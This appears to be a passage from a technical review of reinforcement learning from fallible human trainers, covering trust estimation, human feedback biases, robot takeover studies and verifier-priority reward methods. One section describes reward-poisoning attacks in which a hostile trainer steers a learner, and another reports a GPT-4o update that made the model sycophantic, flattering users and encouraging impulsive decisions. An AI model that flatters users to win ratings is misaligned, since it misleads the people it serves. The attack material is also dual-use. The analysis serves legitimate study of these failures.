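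If the forecaster recalculates the weights from total mistakes, the same liar gets away with about 250 lies, and the average error is 0.2, as guaranteed. But this guarantee lets earlier good advice offset later lies. That may be acceptable for a weather forecast, but not for a robot whose trainer waits until it approaches a staircase to lie. An estimate that gives old evidence less weight has weaker guarantees about the average, but it limits the liar to about 30 recognised lies, however long they were honest beforehand.

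### Asking several trainers again

MTIRL, a system for learning from several fallible trainers, can reassess feedback it has already accepted. It uses the trainers' combined verdict on each action in place of environment reward, so it doesn't learn from both. Each trainer's trust score is (a + 1) / (a + b + 2), where a and b count how often the trainer agreed and disagreed with the combined verdict, with clearer verdicts given more weight. When the agent returns to a familiar state and action, MTIRL recalculates the verdict from the old feedback and the latest trust scores. Its confidence is the difference between the probabilities of the two possible verdicts, and the probability that it asks the trainers again is one minus that confidence. If the verdicts have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, it asks again 40% of the time.

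Guo and colleagues tested MTIRL on a 10 × 10 grid with five simulated trainers who made random errors. When the trainers were right 70% of the time on average, the agent came about 90% of the way to the best solution, compared with about 70% for an agent with a single trainer. Asking the trainers again only in doubtful cases took about a tenth as many questions as asking every time, and gave better results when their average accuracy was between 55% and 90%.

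The review would help against a trainer who builds up trust before lying only while honest trainers decide the verdict. Guo and colleagues assume that more than half the trainers do better than chance, and members of a dishonest majority would earn trust by agreeing with one another. MTIRL also never discounts old verdicts, so a trainer with 98 clear agreements and no disagreements has a trust value of 0.99 and would have to be on the losing side of 99 equally clear verdicts for that value to fall below 0.5.

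### Attacks on agents that learn from both signals

Experiments that attack a combined learner through its trainer appear to be rare. Most tests that researchers call adversarial use a fixed error rate. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, for example, the teacher gives the worst advice with a set probability, regardless of what the student has learned. *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes earlier work by Ye and colleagues in which malicious agents gave false advice to other learners. Ye and colleagues reduced the damage with differential privacy, which limits how much any one contribution can change the result.

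The closest evidence comes from research on reward poisoning, in which an attacker changes the reward before the agent receives it. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020), the attacker can add any number between −Δ and Δ to the reward at each step. A hostile trainer has the same power under reward shaping, as long as βH stays within those limits.

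Zhang and colleagues prove that a Q-learning agent eventually learns the optimal policy despite the attack if

Δ < (1 − γ) × (smallest gap between the best and second-best action values) / 2

The usual conditions for Q-learning to converge apply. In the two-state example, γ is 0.9 and the gap at B is 2.66, so the agent is safe if the trainer can change each reward by less than 0.133. This holds even if the trainer watches the agent's values and changes tactics at every step. The limit is cautious, because a trainer would have to change each reward by about 1.27 to keep the agent circling permanently in this task. A designer who knows roughly how large the gaps are could cap βH accordingly, though a low cap also limits how much a good trainer can help.

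Above the safe limit, an attacker who adapts can be far more effective than one who doesn't. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on a chain of five states, where each move earned −0.1 and reaching the goal earned 1. When Δ was 1, their best adaptive attack took 13 steps to impose the attacker's chosen behaviour. When Δ was 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than fixed ones. With a generous limit and chains of 3 to 12 states, the time a fixed attack needed grew exponentially with the length of the chain, while the time for adaptive attacks grew only linearly. Testing with a fixed error rate can therefore greatly underestimate what a determined trainer could do.

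These attackers knew the task and the learning algorithm and could read the agent's action values, which a human trainer would have to guess from its behaviour. The agents received only the altered reward, so they couldn't tell which part came from the attacker. An agent that uses action biasing receives the trainer's feedback separately and could check it against the environment reward, but Zhang and colleagues did not test such an agent.

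## The errors real trainers make

Most people who train an agent want it to succeed, but their errors rarely resemble the independent errors in most simulations. A simulated trainer usually judges each step separately, by an unchanging standard, and mislabels a fixed share of steps at random. People comment on actions the agent hasn't taken yet, grade it on how much it has improved, and give feedback too late. Their labels can therefore disagree with the optimal policy even when they fully understand the task.

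### Praise and hints

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), had 18 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. It used Q-learning and received −1 for disasters such as putting the eggs in the oven. Participants could use the mouse to send it any reward between −1 and 1, which it treated like any other reward. All but one participant taught it the task.

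On average, 69.8% of the participants' rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly, so their feedback was more positive than its behaviour warranted. Several said the robot would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people stopped criticising the robot because it didn't visibly react.

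When a trainer praises freely, criticism is stronger evidence than praise. Suppose a trainer praises right actions 90% of the time and wrong ones 50% of the time, and the agent tries both equally often. The trainer is then right 70% of the time, and Advise with C = 0.7 changes the odds that an action is right by a factor of 2.3 after either praise or criticism. The correct factors are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for praise and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for criticism. Reward shaping can do worse, because a trainer who comments on every step and praises 70% of them adds an average of 0.4 per step at β = 1. In Arakawa and colleagues' maze, where each step gave a reward of −0.01, an agent with such a trainer could collect more reward by wandering than by finishing.

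Participants could also click on an object to link a reward to it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback, but many people used them as hints about what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which makes sense only as a suggestion to use it. For eight people, fewer than half of these rewards were about the object the robot had last used.

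The robot's learning algorithm did not account for which object a person had clicked. If the robot had just put down the spoon and someone rewarded the bowl as a hint, the robot learned that putting down the spoon was good. People are likely to give the same hint whenever the robot reaches the same point, so this error can repeat even though the person's opinion was correct. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) describes a remedy for a related problem from later work by Thomaz and Breazeal. When people had a separate button for encouragement, they used the feedback channel to encourage the agent less often, and the agent performed better.

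### Grading on improvement

People also judge an action by comparing it with what the agent usually does. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. "Bad" dogs walked through the green squares, "alright" dogs took an unnecessarily long way round them, and "good" dogs took the shortest permitted route. The researchers told workers in advance which kind of dog they had.

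The dogs didn't learn. Each repeated its usual behaviour for two episodes, then took the long way round in the third. Workers rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, labelled from a mild electric shock to treats. The table gives their ratings for the first step of the third episode, which was the same for every dog.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
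| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Only the ratings for bad dogs differed significantly from the others. Workers who praised the step were wrong by the definition of consistency C, because it was not on the shortest route. However, they knew the shortest route was the goal and were rewarding an improvement. A minority must have punished even the improved dog quite severely, because the mean for bad dogs is far below the median.

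MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the advantage function describes such feedback well. The advantage of an action is its value minus the average value of what the agent currently does in that state:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Suppose the cliff agent, in the square above the leftmost piece of cliff, steps off half the time and otherwise takes the detour. Its average return from that square, counting repeated falls, is −108. The detour's return is −6, so its advantage is +102. Later the agent always moves right, for a return of −4. The detour's advantage is now −2, and that of moving right has fallen from +104 to 0. A trainer whose feedback matched the advantage would first praise the detour and later criticise it, and would stop praising the best move once the agent always made it.

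An environment reward can't behave like this, because it depends on the state and the action but not on the agent's policy. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the main theoretical contribution of research on human trainers is the recognition that human feedback is not such a reward. MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH, the forerunner of Deep COACH, to use feedback as an estimate of the advantage. If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a policy that small changes can't improve. But the trainer can only estimate the agent's policy by watching the agent, and COACH has no environment reward to correct a poor estimate.

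### When an improving agent makes its trainer look unreliable

A combined learner that assumes a fixed standard can misread this kind of feedback as a change of criteria. If the trainer praises the detour ten times and later criticises it ten times, the labels cancel out. An agent that estimates C from them would judge the trainer close to random, even though the trainer wanted the shortest safe route all along. Giving recent labels more weight would help, because they reflect the agent's present behaviour.

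Advise could also get stuck on the detour partway through learning. After enough praise for the detour, the agent takes it almost every time, as it would with the nervous trainer. The detour's advantage then falls to about zero, and the trainer stops giving feedback. The trainer would praise moving right, but the agent almost never tries it. Each piece of praise was reasonable when the trainer gave it, but together they lock the agent into the detour.

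A trainer who says less as training goes on may be tired, or may just have stopped praising routine successes. A tired trainer also misses mistakes, while an attentive one still objects to them. If a trainer used to comment on 80% of mistakes and is still as attentive, they would let five in a row pass only about once in 3,000 times. To use this test, the agent has to know which of its actions were mistakes, which it can sometimes learn from the environment reward.

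An agent could also make mistakes on purpose to see whether the trainer objects. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, by Li, Hung and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment by Knox and others in which agents chose worse actions whenever feedback became sparse. Trainers gave more feedback overall, but the agents performed worse than ordinary TAMER agents.

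Trainers may not always give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues cite several earlier studies where they did, and acknowledge that the trainers' fatigue could explain the decline as well as the agent's improvement could. Thomaz and colleagues also expected a decline, but their participants gave feedback at a rising rate over the first three quarters of training, averaging 0.77 rewards per action overall. Some participants explained that they gave more once they realised the robot was learning from their feedback. A simulated trainer with a constant feedback likelihood L reproduces neither pattern.

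### What silence means

Cederborg and colleagues studied trainers' silence by having 26 volunteers judge recorded games of Pac-Man. Everyone saw the same moves and could press one key for a correct action, another for a bad one, or neither. A Q-learning agent then played 1,000 games using policy shaping, with all the labels available from the start and C set to 0.7. The table gives the agent's average score over those games on two boards.

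| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No trainer | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

Human trainers did better than the simulated trainer, which Cederborg and colleagues had not expected. The simulated trainer followed one policy that always won and criticised any move that departed from it, even if the move led to a win by another route, while people accepted several ways of winning. Griffith and colleagues' simulated trainer had the same limitation. A simulated trainer with no random errors is therefore not an upper limit on how well people can train an agent.

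The volunteers were silent after about 30% of moves. Telling some of them that silence would count as approval made their labels less useful. They had already judged the same games, in mirror image, without such instructions. Tiredness from that first round is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because volunteers who were told that silence meant disapproval did almost as well as before.

The researchers also varied how the agent interpreted silence. Treating it as approval worked better than treating it as disapproval, even with people who had been told that it meant disapproval. Part of this advantage arose because the recorded play was much better than random. An agent that treated every recorded move as good, regardless of the volunteers' feedback, did better than one that treated every move as bad. Cederborg and colleagues therefore call for tests on other tasks before anyone concludes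 that people generally mean silence as approval.

By Bayes' rule, silence should multiply the odds that an action is right by

P(silence after a right action) / P(silence after a wrong action)

If a trainer is silent after 30% of right actions and 30% of wrong ones, silence carries no information, since the factor (the first rate divided by the second) is 1. If the trainer later stops praising routine successes, silence might follow 80% of right actions and 20% of wrong ones, which raises the factor to 4. If the trainer then leaves the room, the factor returns to 1. Silence can therefore mean different things within one session. TAMER ignores silence, which amounts to using a factor of 1 throughout. This loses some information, but the agent never mistakes an absent trainer for a satisfied one.

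### Judging an action or suggesting one

The accuracy of feedback can depend more on what kind of feedback a system asks for than on who gives it. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bignold, Cruz and colleagues had 20 university students train a Mountain Car agent. None had experience with machine learning, and the researchers explained the best strategy to all of them beforehand. Ten students gave evaluative advice by approving or disapproving of the car's last action, which raised or lowered its reward by 1. The other ten gave informative advice by telling the car to accelerate left or right, and it obeyed.

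Students who suggested actions (informative advice) were right about 95% of the time and responded on 47% of steps. Those who judged the agent's actions (evaluative advice) were right about 48% of the time and responded on 27% of steps. Bignold and colleagues based their simulated trainers on these rates. The students who suggested actions advised the car on more than twice as many steps as the others (p = 0.037). The difference in response rate, 47% against 27%, is less certain (p = 0.11). The researchers counted it as significant by setting their threshold at 0.1146, which is exactly the p-value of another of their comparisons.

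They suspect that delay caused most of the evaluative errors. Each step lasted half a second, and according to MacGlashan and colleagues, human feedback usually lags by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so many judgements would have arrived one step late. The best action in Mountain Car usually stays the same from one step to the next, so a late "accelerate left" is still good advice. But an untrained car changes its action almost at random, so late approval may go to the opposite action. The map of errors fits this explanation, since informative advice went wrong mainly where the best action changes, while evaluative errors occurred everywhere.

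The students' accuracy of 48% understates how informative their labels were, because people prefer to give praise. The students praised 66% of the actions they judged, while an untrained car picks the best of its three actions about a third of the time. If they had pressed the keys without looking, they would have been right 1/3 × 0.66 + 2/3 × 0.34 = 45% of the time. On the same assumptions, an accuracy of 48% means they praised right actions 72% of the time and wrong ones 63%. Their praise was therefore weak evidence in favour of an action, but an agent that had estimated C at 0.48 would have treated it as weak evidence against the action.

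### Keeping trainers interested

Bored trainers may give worse feedback as well as less of it. Bignold and colleagues describe a study by Cakmak and Thomaz in which the learner constantly asked people questions. Some said afterwards that they had lost track of what they were teaching.

Li and colleagues tried to keep trainers interested by showing them more about the agent. They analysed data from 51 people who trained TAMER agents, which learned only from the trainer, to play Tetris online as often as they liked for a week. A control group of 16 saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a graph of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, and the other 19 saw the game with a graph of how uncertain the agent was about each move. The agent counted as uncertain when it had received little feedback in similar positions.

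| What trainers saw | Training time | Amount of feedback | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | 1 | 1 | 927 |
| Game and performance graph | 3.2 times | 2.7 times | 1,242 |
| Game and uncertainty graph | 2.3 times | 4.9 times | 645 |

Both graphs led trainers to train for longer and give more feedback. Li and colleagues write in their abstract that performance improved only with the performance graph, but neither group's final score differed significantly from the control group's (p = 0.27 and 0.24). The experiment does show that almost five times as much feedback doesn't guarantee a better agent.

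The researchers think people tried to improve whatever their graph measured. Those who saw the uncertainty graph gave feedback in a wider range of positions, including many where the pieces were stacked high in the middle. Feedback there could lower the bars on the graph but probably taught the agent little. Those who saw the performance graph concentrated on a narrower range of positions. Their agents placed 6.7 times as many pieces as the control group's, so they gave feedback less often per piece. A trainer can therefore have a low feedback likelihood L even when the training was long and apparently useful.

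### A simulated and a human adviser on the same task

*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) compared simulated and human advice. The agent had to cross a 12 × 12 frozen lake in which a fifth of the squares were holes. It earned 1 for reaching the far corner and nothing otherwise, so it could earn at most 10,000 in 10,000 episodes. Before learning began, the adviser rated squares from −2 to +2, and the agent adjusted its starting policy to match. The simulated adviser rated either every square or only the holes and the goal. The human adviser was one of the researchers, who had the full map and rated 10% or 5% of the squares.

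The table gives total rewards averaged over 30 runs. An agent with no advice earned 698.

| Declared uncertainty | Simulated, all squares | Simulated, holes and goal | Human, 10% of squares | Human, 5% of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

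The uncertainty in the first column controls how strongly the agent uses the advice. Dagenais and David set it themselves, and it is not an error rate. They describe each rating of a square by three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the square is good, disbelief, and uncertainty u. A rating of −2 has a belief of 0 and a disbelief of 1 − u. Suppose the agent is next to a hole and initially gives each of its four moves a 25% chance. If the hole is rated −2, the chance of stepping into it falls to 0 with u = 0, but only to 22% with u = 0.8. The advice is equally correct in both cases, whereas an adviser who was wrong 80% of the time would send the agent towards the holes.

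The results therefore show what an agent loses by discounting good advice. With u at 0.6 or above, advised agents did not differ significantly from the agent with no advice, so even the rise from 698 to 1,109 may be due to chance. The tests didn't include the opposite mistake of trusting bad advice completely. If the adviser wrongly rated a safe square −2 with u = 0, the agent's chance of entering it would start at zero. An agent that explores only by following its own policy would never learn that the square was safe.

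The human who rated 10% of squares did about as well as the simulated adviser who rated only the holes and the goal, and had higher averages from u = 0.4 upwards. This is probably because a person can pick the squares that matter most and recommend safe ones as well as warn about holes. But this person had a complete map and had designed the experiment, so we can't infer much about ordinary trainers from the result.

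### Which simulated trainers resemble people

*An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* proposes ways to simulate several human traits, including delay, a preference for praise and gaps in knowledge, but the 36 simulated trainers in its experiment differed only in how often they gave feedback and how often it was right. The table compares the main ways of simulating errors with what real trainers did.

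| Simulated error | Match with people |
|---|---|
| Every label has the same chance of being wrong | Poor. Accuracy varied with the situation and the type of feedback |
| Feedback arrives at a constant rate | Poor. The rate rose in one study and fell in others |
| Wrong actions get praise more often than right ones get criticism | Good for evaluative feedback |
| Labels sometimes arrive a step late | Good for evaluative feedback on fast tasks |
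| The trainer is always wrong in certain states | Good for misconceptions, such as Scherf and colleagues' participants sorting objects by colour |
| The trainer switches to a new goal | Poor for trainers who grade on improvement, since their goal stays the same |
| The trainer accepts only one winning policy | Poor. People accepted several |

To stand in for real people, a simulated trainer has to match where they make errors as well as their average accuracy. Bignold and colleagues matched the average accuracy in their study of stored advice, but their simulated trainers made errors at random in any state. The students' wrong suggestions clustered where the best action changes, which is where the car has to change direction. An agent that stored the students' advice would have had few errors over most of the track and many at those points, and the simulation couldn't show whether it would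 recover from the clustered errors.

Feedback that depends on the agent's policy is harder to simulate, because the trainer's standard has to change as the agent learns. In a small grid, a program could recalculate each action's advantage under the agent's current policy, then praise or criticise the action, or stay silent if the advantage is close to zero. A designer could then test whether Advise gets stuck on the detour at the cliff, and whether an agent that estimates C starts to discount feedback from a trainer whose goal never changed.

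## Evidence from robots and systems in public use

Researchers can count a trainer's mistakes in a simulation because they know which actions are optimal. They usually don't know this for systems in public use, so they don't know the trainers' true consistency C either. Testing for graceful degradation also requires comparing the system with a second copy that learns without trainers, and such a copy seldom exists. Some of the best-known cases lack either human feedback or environment reward.

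### Cobot and its 254 trainers

Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where people chatted and typed gestures. It learned only from users' feedback, with no environment reward. It spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty people. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as staying silent, raising a topic, introducing two users, or starting a "roll call", a word game in which people announce that they share a feeling. Anyone could reward or punish it with a command, and it counted gestures such as "hug" and "spank" as weaker feedback.

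*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) reports on an agent called Cobot from 10 May to 10 October 2000. Cobot took 63,123 of the actions it was learning to choose among, and users gave feedback on 3,171 of them (about 5%). Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer. For most users, Cobot's learned policy stayed close to random choice. The most active trainer, User M, gave feedback 594 times, and the policy Cobot learned for her chose roll calls 99% of the time, compared with 22% for random choice. User S, who gave feedback 69 times, preferred remarks about the mood of the room. Cobot's policy for S chose these 38% of the time, compared with 11% at random.

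Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, which would normally mean an agent was getting worse. Isbell and colleagues offer two other explanations: users tire of anything no longer new, and satisfied users stop giving feedback. They support the second by noting that M and S gave less feedback even though Cobot had learned their preferences. However, they measured those preferences by the feedback M and S had given during the trial. Someone who enjoyed roll calls in May and was bored with them by August could also have given plenty of praise early on and then stopped giving feedback. An independent measure of success might have shown which explanation was right, but Cobot had none.

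Cobot credited some of the feedback to the wrong action. It also replied to people who spoke to it, using a program that did not learn. If a user rewarded or punished one of these replies, Cobot credited the feedback to the last action it had chosen for itself. Nobody knows how often this happened.

Other feedback only looked inconsistent. User O disliked roll calls mainly when there had already been several, or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. Cobot could learn this because its description of the situation included recent roll calls. Without that information, O would have appeared to sometimes reward and sometimes punish the same action, and a method that estimates C from repeated labels would have rated O as unreliable.

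Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, explain how they kept a few enthusiastic users from dominating what Cobot learned. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and chose its actions from a mixture of the policies of the users in the room. If it had learned a single policy from everyone, about 19% of the actions with feedback would have included feedback from one user, M. With separate policies, a bad trainer affects Cobot only while present, but the trainer's mistakes remain uncorrected and affect Cobot again whenever the trainer returns. A person with several accounts in the room would also get several shares of the mixture.

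The LambdaMOO trial had no comparison group. Isbell and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to replicate because LambdaMOO is a community of people around the world.

### Robots that people can take over

HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning) learns from both a human trainer and environment reward. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it to train real robot arms on tasks such as fitting a timing belt and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. The environment reward is 1 when a trained classifier labels the task complete and 0 otherwise. A human operator watches the robot and can take over at any moment with a hand controller.

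This is a form of control sharing in which the operator decides when to step in. The robot starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and each update draws half its data from demonstrations and half from the robot's experience during training. It adjusts its action values towards

r + γQ(s′,a′)

where r is the classifier's reward and a′ is an action from the robot's own policy in the next state. As in Q-learning, this target doesn't depend on who chose the action, so the robot learns what a clumsy correction led to and gets no instruction to copy it. With neural networks and an hour or two of training there is no guarantee that the values become correct, though, and poor corrections still use up time on the robot.

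The robots reached nearly perfect success rates on almost all tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots that learned by imitation from the same amount of human data, and finished the tasks 1.8 times as fast. This comparison doesn't vary the quality of the corrections, so it can't show how much bad ones would lower performance.

The environment reward can also be wrong here, because it comes from a classifier. If the classifier accepted a badly fitted belt, the robot would learn to fit belts badly. An operator could keep taking over to fit the belt properly, but the robot's value estimates would not rate the better fit any higher.

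### How good the corrections are

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of human corrections directly. Eight people familiar with teleoperating robots supervised HIL-SERL training on three tasks. Because the robots were simulated, the researchers could train a separate reference policy for each task and use its values to grade about 40,000 steps of human control.

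In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person stepped in. In 83%, it made slower progress than the reference policy would have. The person's action was better than the robot's own choice in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the person, so the least accurate operator was barely better than a coin toss. (These figures are not values of C, which compares feedback with the best action rather than with the robot's choice.)

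People tended to take over after the robot's progress had stalled for several steps, rather than right after a single bad move. A takeover is therefore weak evidence that the robot's last action was bad. One method in the comparison penalises the robot for whatever it did just before a takeover, and this method failed to learn within the time allowed when real people supervised the robot.

The grades may be too harsh. For each action, Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how many steps the robot would need to reach the goal afterwards, and divided this by the number it would need after the best action. The average was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations, which is surprisingly high for single movements. If the goal is 50 steps away, a wrong move that takes one more step to undo gives a ratio of only 52/50, or 1.04. Some corrections may have been made very close to the goal or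 caused accidents such as dropping the object. The reference values may also have been inaccurate in situations the reference policy rarely visited. If that policy always grasped a can from the left, its estimates for grasping from the right would have little basis. The researchers think people and robots often settled on different solutions that both worked.

### Using corrections without trusting them

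Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the reward for every action a person takes during a takeover. It keeps two sets of action values. The first learns from environment reward alone. The second, which guides the robot's policy, moves towards

r + bonus + γQ₁(s′,a′)

where Q₁ is the first set. Because Q₁ contains no bonus, the bonus counts only for the present action, as in action biasing. With a single set of values, the bonus would spread back to the situations that make people step in, and the robot would come to value its own mistakes. In a test on a 20 × 20 grid, an agent with a single set got stuck in this way, while one with two sets learned to reach the goal.

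The size of the bonus limits how bad a correction can be and still rank above the best action. Suppose success is worth 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the bonus is 0.025, the value used in simulation. At 100 steps from the goal, a correction ranks above the best action in the second set of values if it delays success by no more than seven steps. At ten steps from the goal, the limit is two steps.

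The average bonus for an action also shrinks as the robot repeats the action on its own. If a person has taken an action ten times in some situation and the robot has since taken it 90 times, only a tenth of those experiences carry the bonus, so the average is 0.0025. A mistaken correction therefore loses influence as the robot tries it, unless the person keeps repeating it. However, Q-OIL also trains the policy to imitate past corrections directly, with a fixed weight of 0.1, and this influence does not fade in the same way.

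Operator skill varied only in simulation, where partly trained policies stood in for people. With perfect operators, most methods did well, including those that only imitate. As the operators got worse, Q-OIL continued to outperform the others, and by the widest margin with the weakest operators, which completed between 42% and 58% of tasks on their own.

On a real single-arm robot, with one person supervising all the training, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of the other methods. A further test on two-armed robots compared Q-OIL with a method that differs mainly in having no bonus. Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while the other method never did. In a task that involved pouring coffee beans, Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the other method in three, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18, Fisher's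 exact test).

All the methods that Teegavarapu and colleagues compared with Q-OIL learn from takeovers, so the results show which method makes the best use of fallible help, but not whether a robot with a poor operator ends up worse than one with no operator. The experiments with Arakawa and colleagues' robot car and with the arm that used REPaIR don't answer that question either.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

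In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company thinks went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules and liked by users. The update added another reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

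A new reward can do this even if nobody lowers the weight of the old one. Suppose the old reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings average 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published the real ones. Under the old reward alone, the honest answer scores 0.2 higher. Adding the ratings with weight β changes that lead to 0.2 − 0.4β, so the flattering answer scores higher once β exceeds 0.5. If users consistently prefer agreeable answers, the error is systematic, and collecting more ratings would not fix it.

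The evidence that the ratings caused the problem is incomplete. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI says each change may have contributed. It doesn't report a training run that left out only the new reward, which would have isolated the reward's effect. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement published within days of the release, attributes more of the problem to the ratings and says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

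Before the release, OpenAI made a rough comparison by giving the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But such tests rely on measures like thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they probably shared the new reward's bias. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. None of its pre-release checks tested for sycophancy.

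The other rewards were not environment reward in the strict sense, because helpfulness and safety can't be computed from rules as a game's score can. Correctness comes closest, but only for questions with answers that a program can check. OpenAI doesn't say what its primary reward measured. The case therefore shows that a reward from users can outweigh other rewards, but not how a combined learner handles a conflict between user feedback and a task reward known to be right. The model also didn't recover by learning; OpenAI noticed the problem after the release, changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap and then restored the earlier version.

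### Giving the checkable reward priority

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) present HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), a research method for training language models on mathematics problems. It limits how far a learned reward can override a checkable one. They did not test it in a public service. A verifier program compares each final answer with a reference answer and scores it 1 or 0. A second program, the reward model, also scores answers, having been trained on examples of better and worse ones. The reward model takes the place of the human trainer, although it specialises in mathematics and does not use ratings from the public.

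The language model writes several answers to each problem. HERO separates those that pass the verifier from those that fail, then rescales the reward model's scores within each group:

- Failed answers get a reward between −a and a.
- Passed answers get a reward between 1 − b and 1 + b.

If a and b are both 0.05, the best failed answer gets 0.05 and the worst passed answer gets 0.95. The reward model can change the order within a group, but it can't rank a failed answer above a passed one as long as the ranges don't overlap.

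The reward model still influences training in two other ways. The spread of its scores determines how much each problem counts, with a weight between 0.5 and 2. And when the verifier passes or fails all the answers to a problem, only the reward model's scores distinguish them. This is deliberate, because the underlying algorithm, GRPO, learns from differences between answers to the same problem and would learn nothing from identical marks.

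A small value of a may not limit the reward model's influence on problems where every answer fails. The standard version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of −0.05 and 0.05 for two failed answers then become −1 and +1, just as rewards of 0 and 1 for a failed and a passed answer would. If HERO keeps this step, the reward model's mistakes have their full effect on problems the language model can't yet solve.

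The verifier also makes mistakes. Tao and colleagues measured the error rates of several judges on 750 answers to 250 problems that they chose because the answers are hard to check automatically.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule-based verifier | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Reward model, low passing score | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, high passing score | 62.4% | 18.1% |

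Even the best verifier rejected nearly a third of the correct answers. HERO groups these with the failed answers, so the reward model can rank them above other failed answers but not above any that passed. Giving the verifier priority protects against the reward model's mistakes, but it also leaves the verifier's own mistakes in place.

The next table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model. The first number in each cell is the average score on four tests whose answers are easy to check, and the second is the average on two tests whose answers are hard to check. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 and 47.1.

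| Training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Both | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every row with both language models. This resembles Knox and Stone's strict test, in which a combined learner must beat each of its signals used alone. After training on hard-to-check problems with only the verifier, the model scored slightly lower on the easy-to-check tests than before reinforcement learning. HERO scored much higher on those tests, so the learned reward helped make up for the verifier's faulty reward.

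Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. One of the hard-to-check tests has 250 problems with one answer each, which gives a standard error of about 3 points. On that test, HERO scored 59.0 after training on hard-to-check problems, and the reward model alone scored 59.2. Another language model graded the hard-to-check tests, so those scores also contain grading errors.

None of these results shows how HERO would perform with a badly biased reward model. When Tao and colleagues replaced their reward model with one about ten times as large, the scores barely changed. They also report that simply blending the two rewards tends to make training unstable. The best range for the reward model's scores, set by the parameter *a*, depended on the verifier. Setting *a* to 0.05 worked best on problems the verifier could check, while 0.1 or 0.2 worked better when the training set included many correct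 answers that the verifier would reject.
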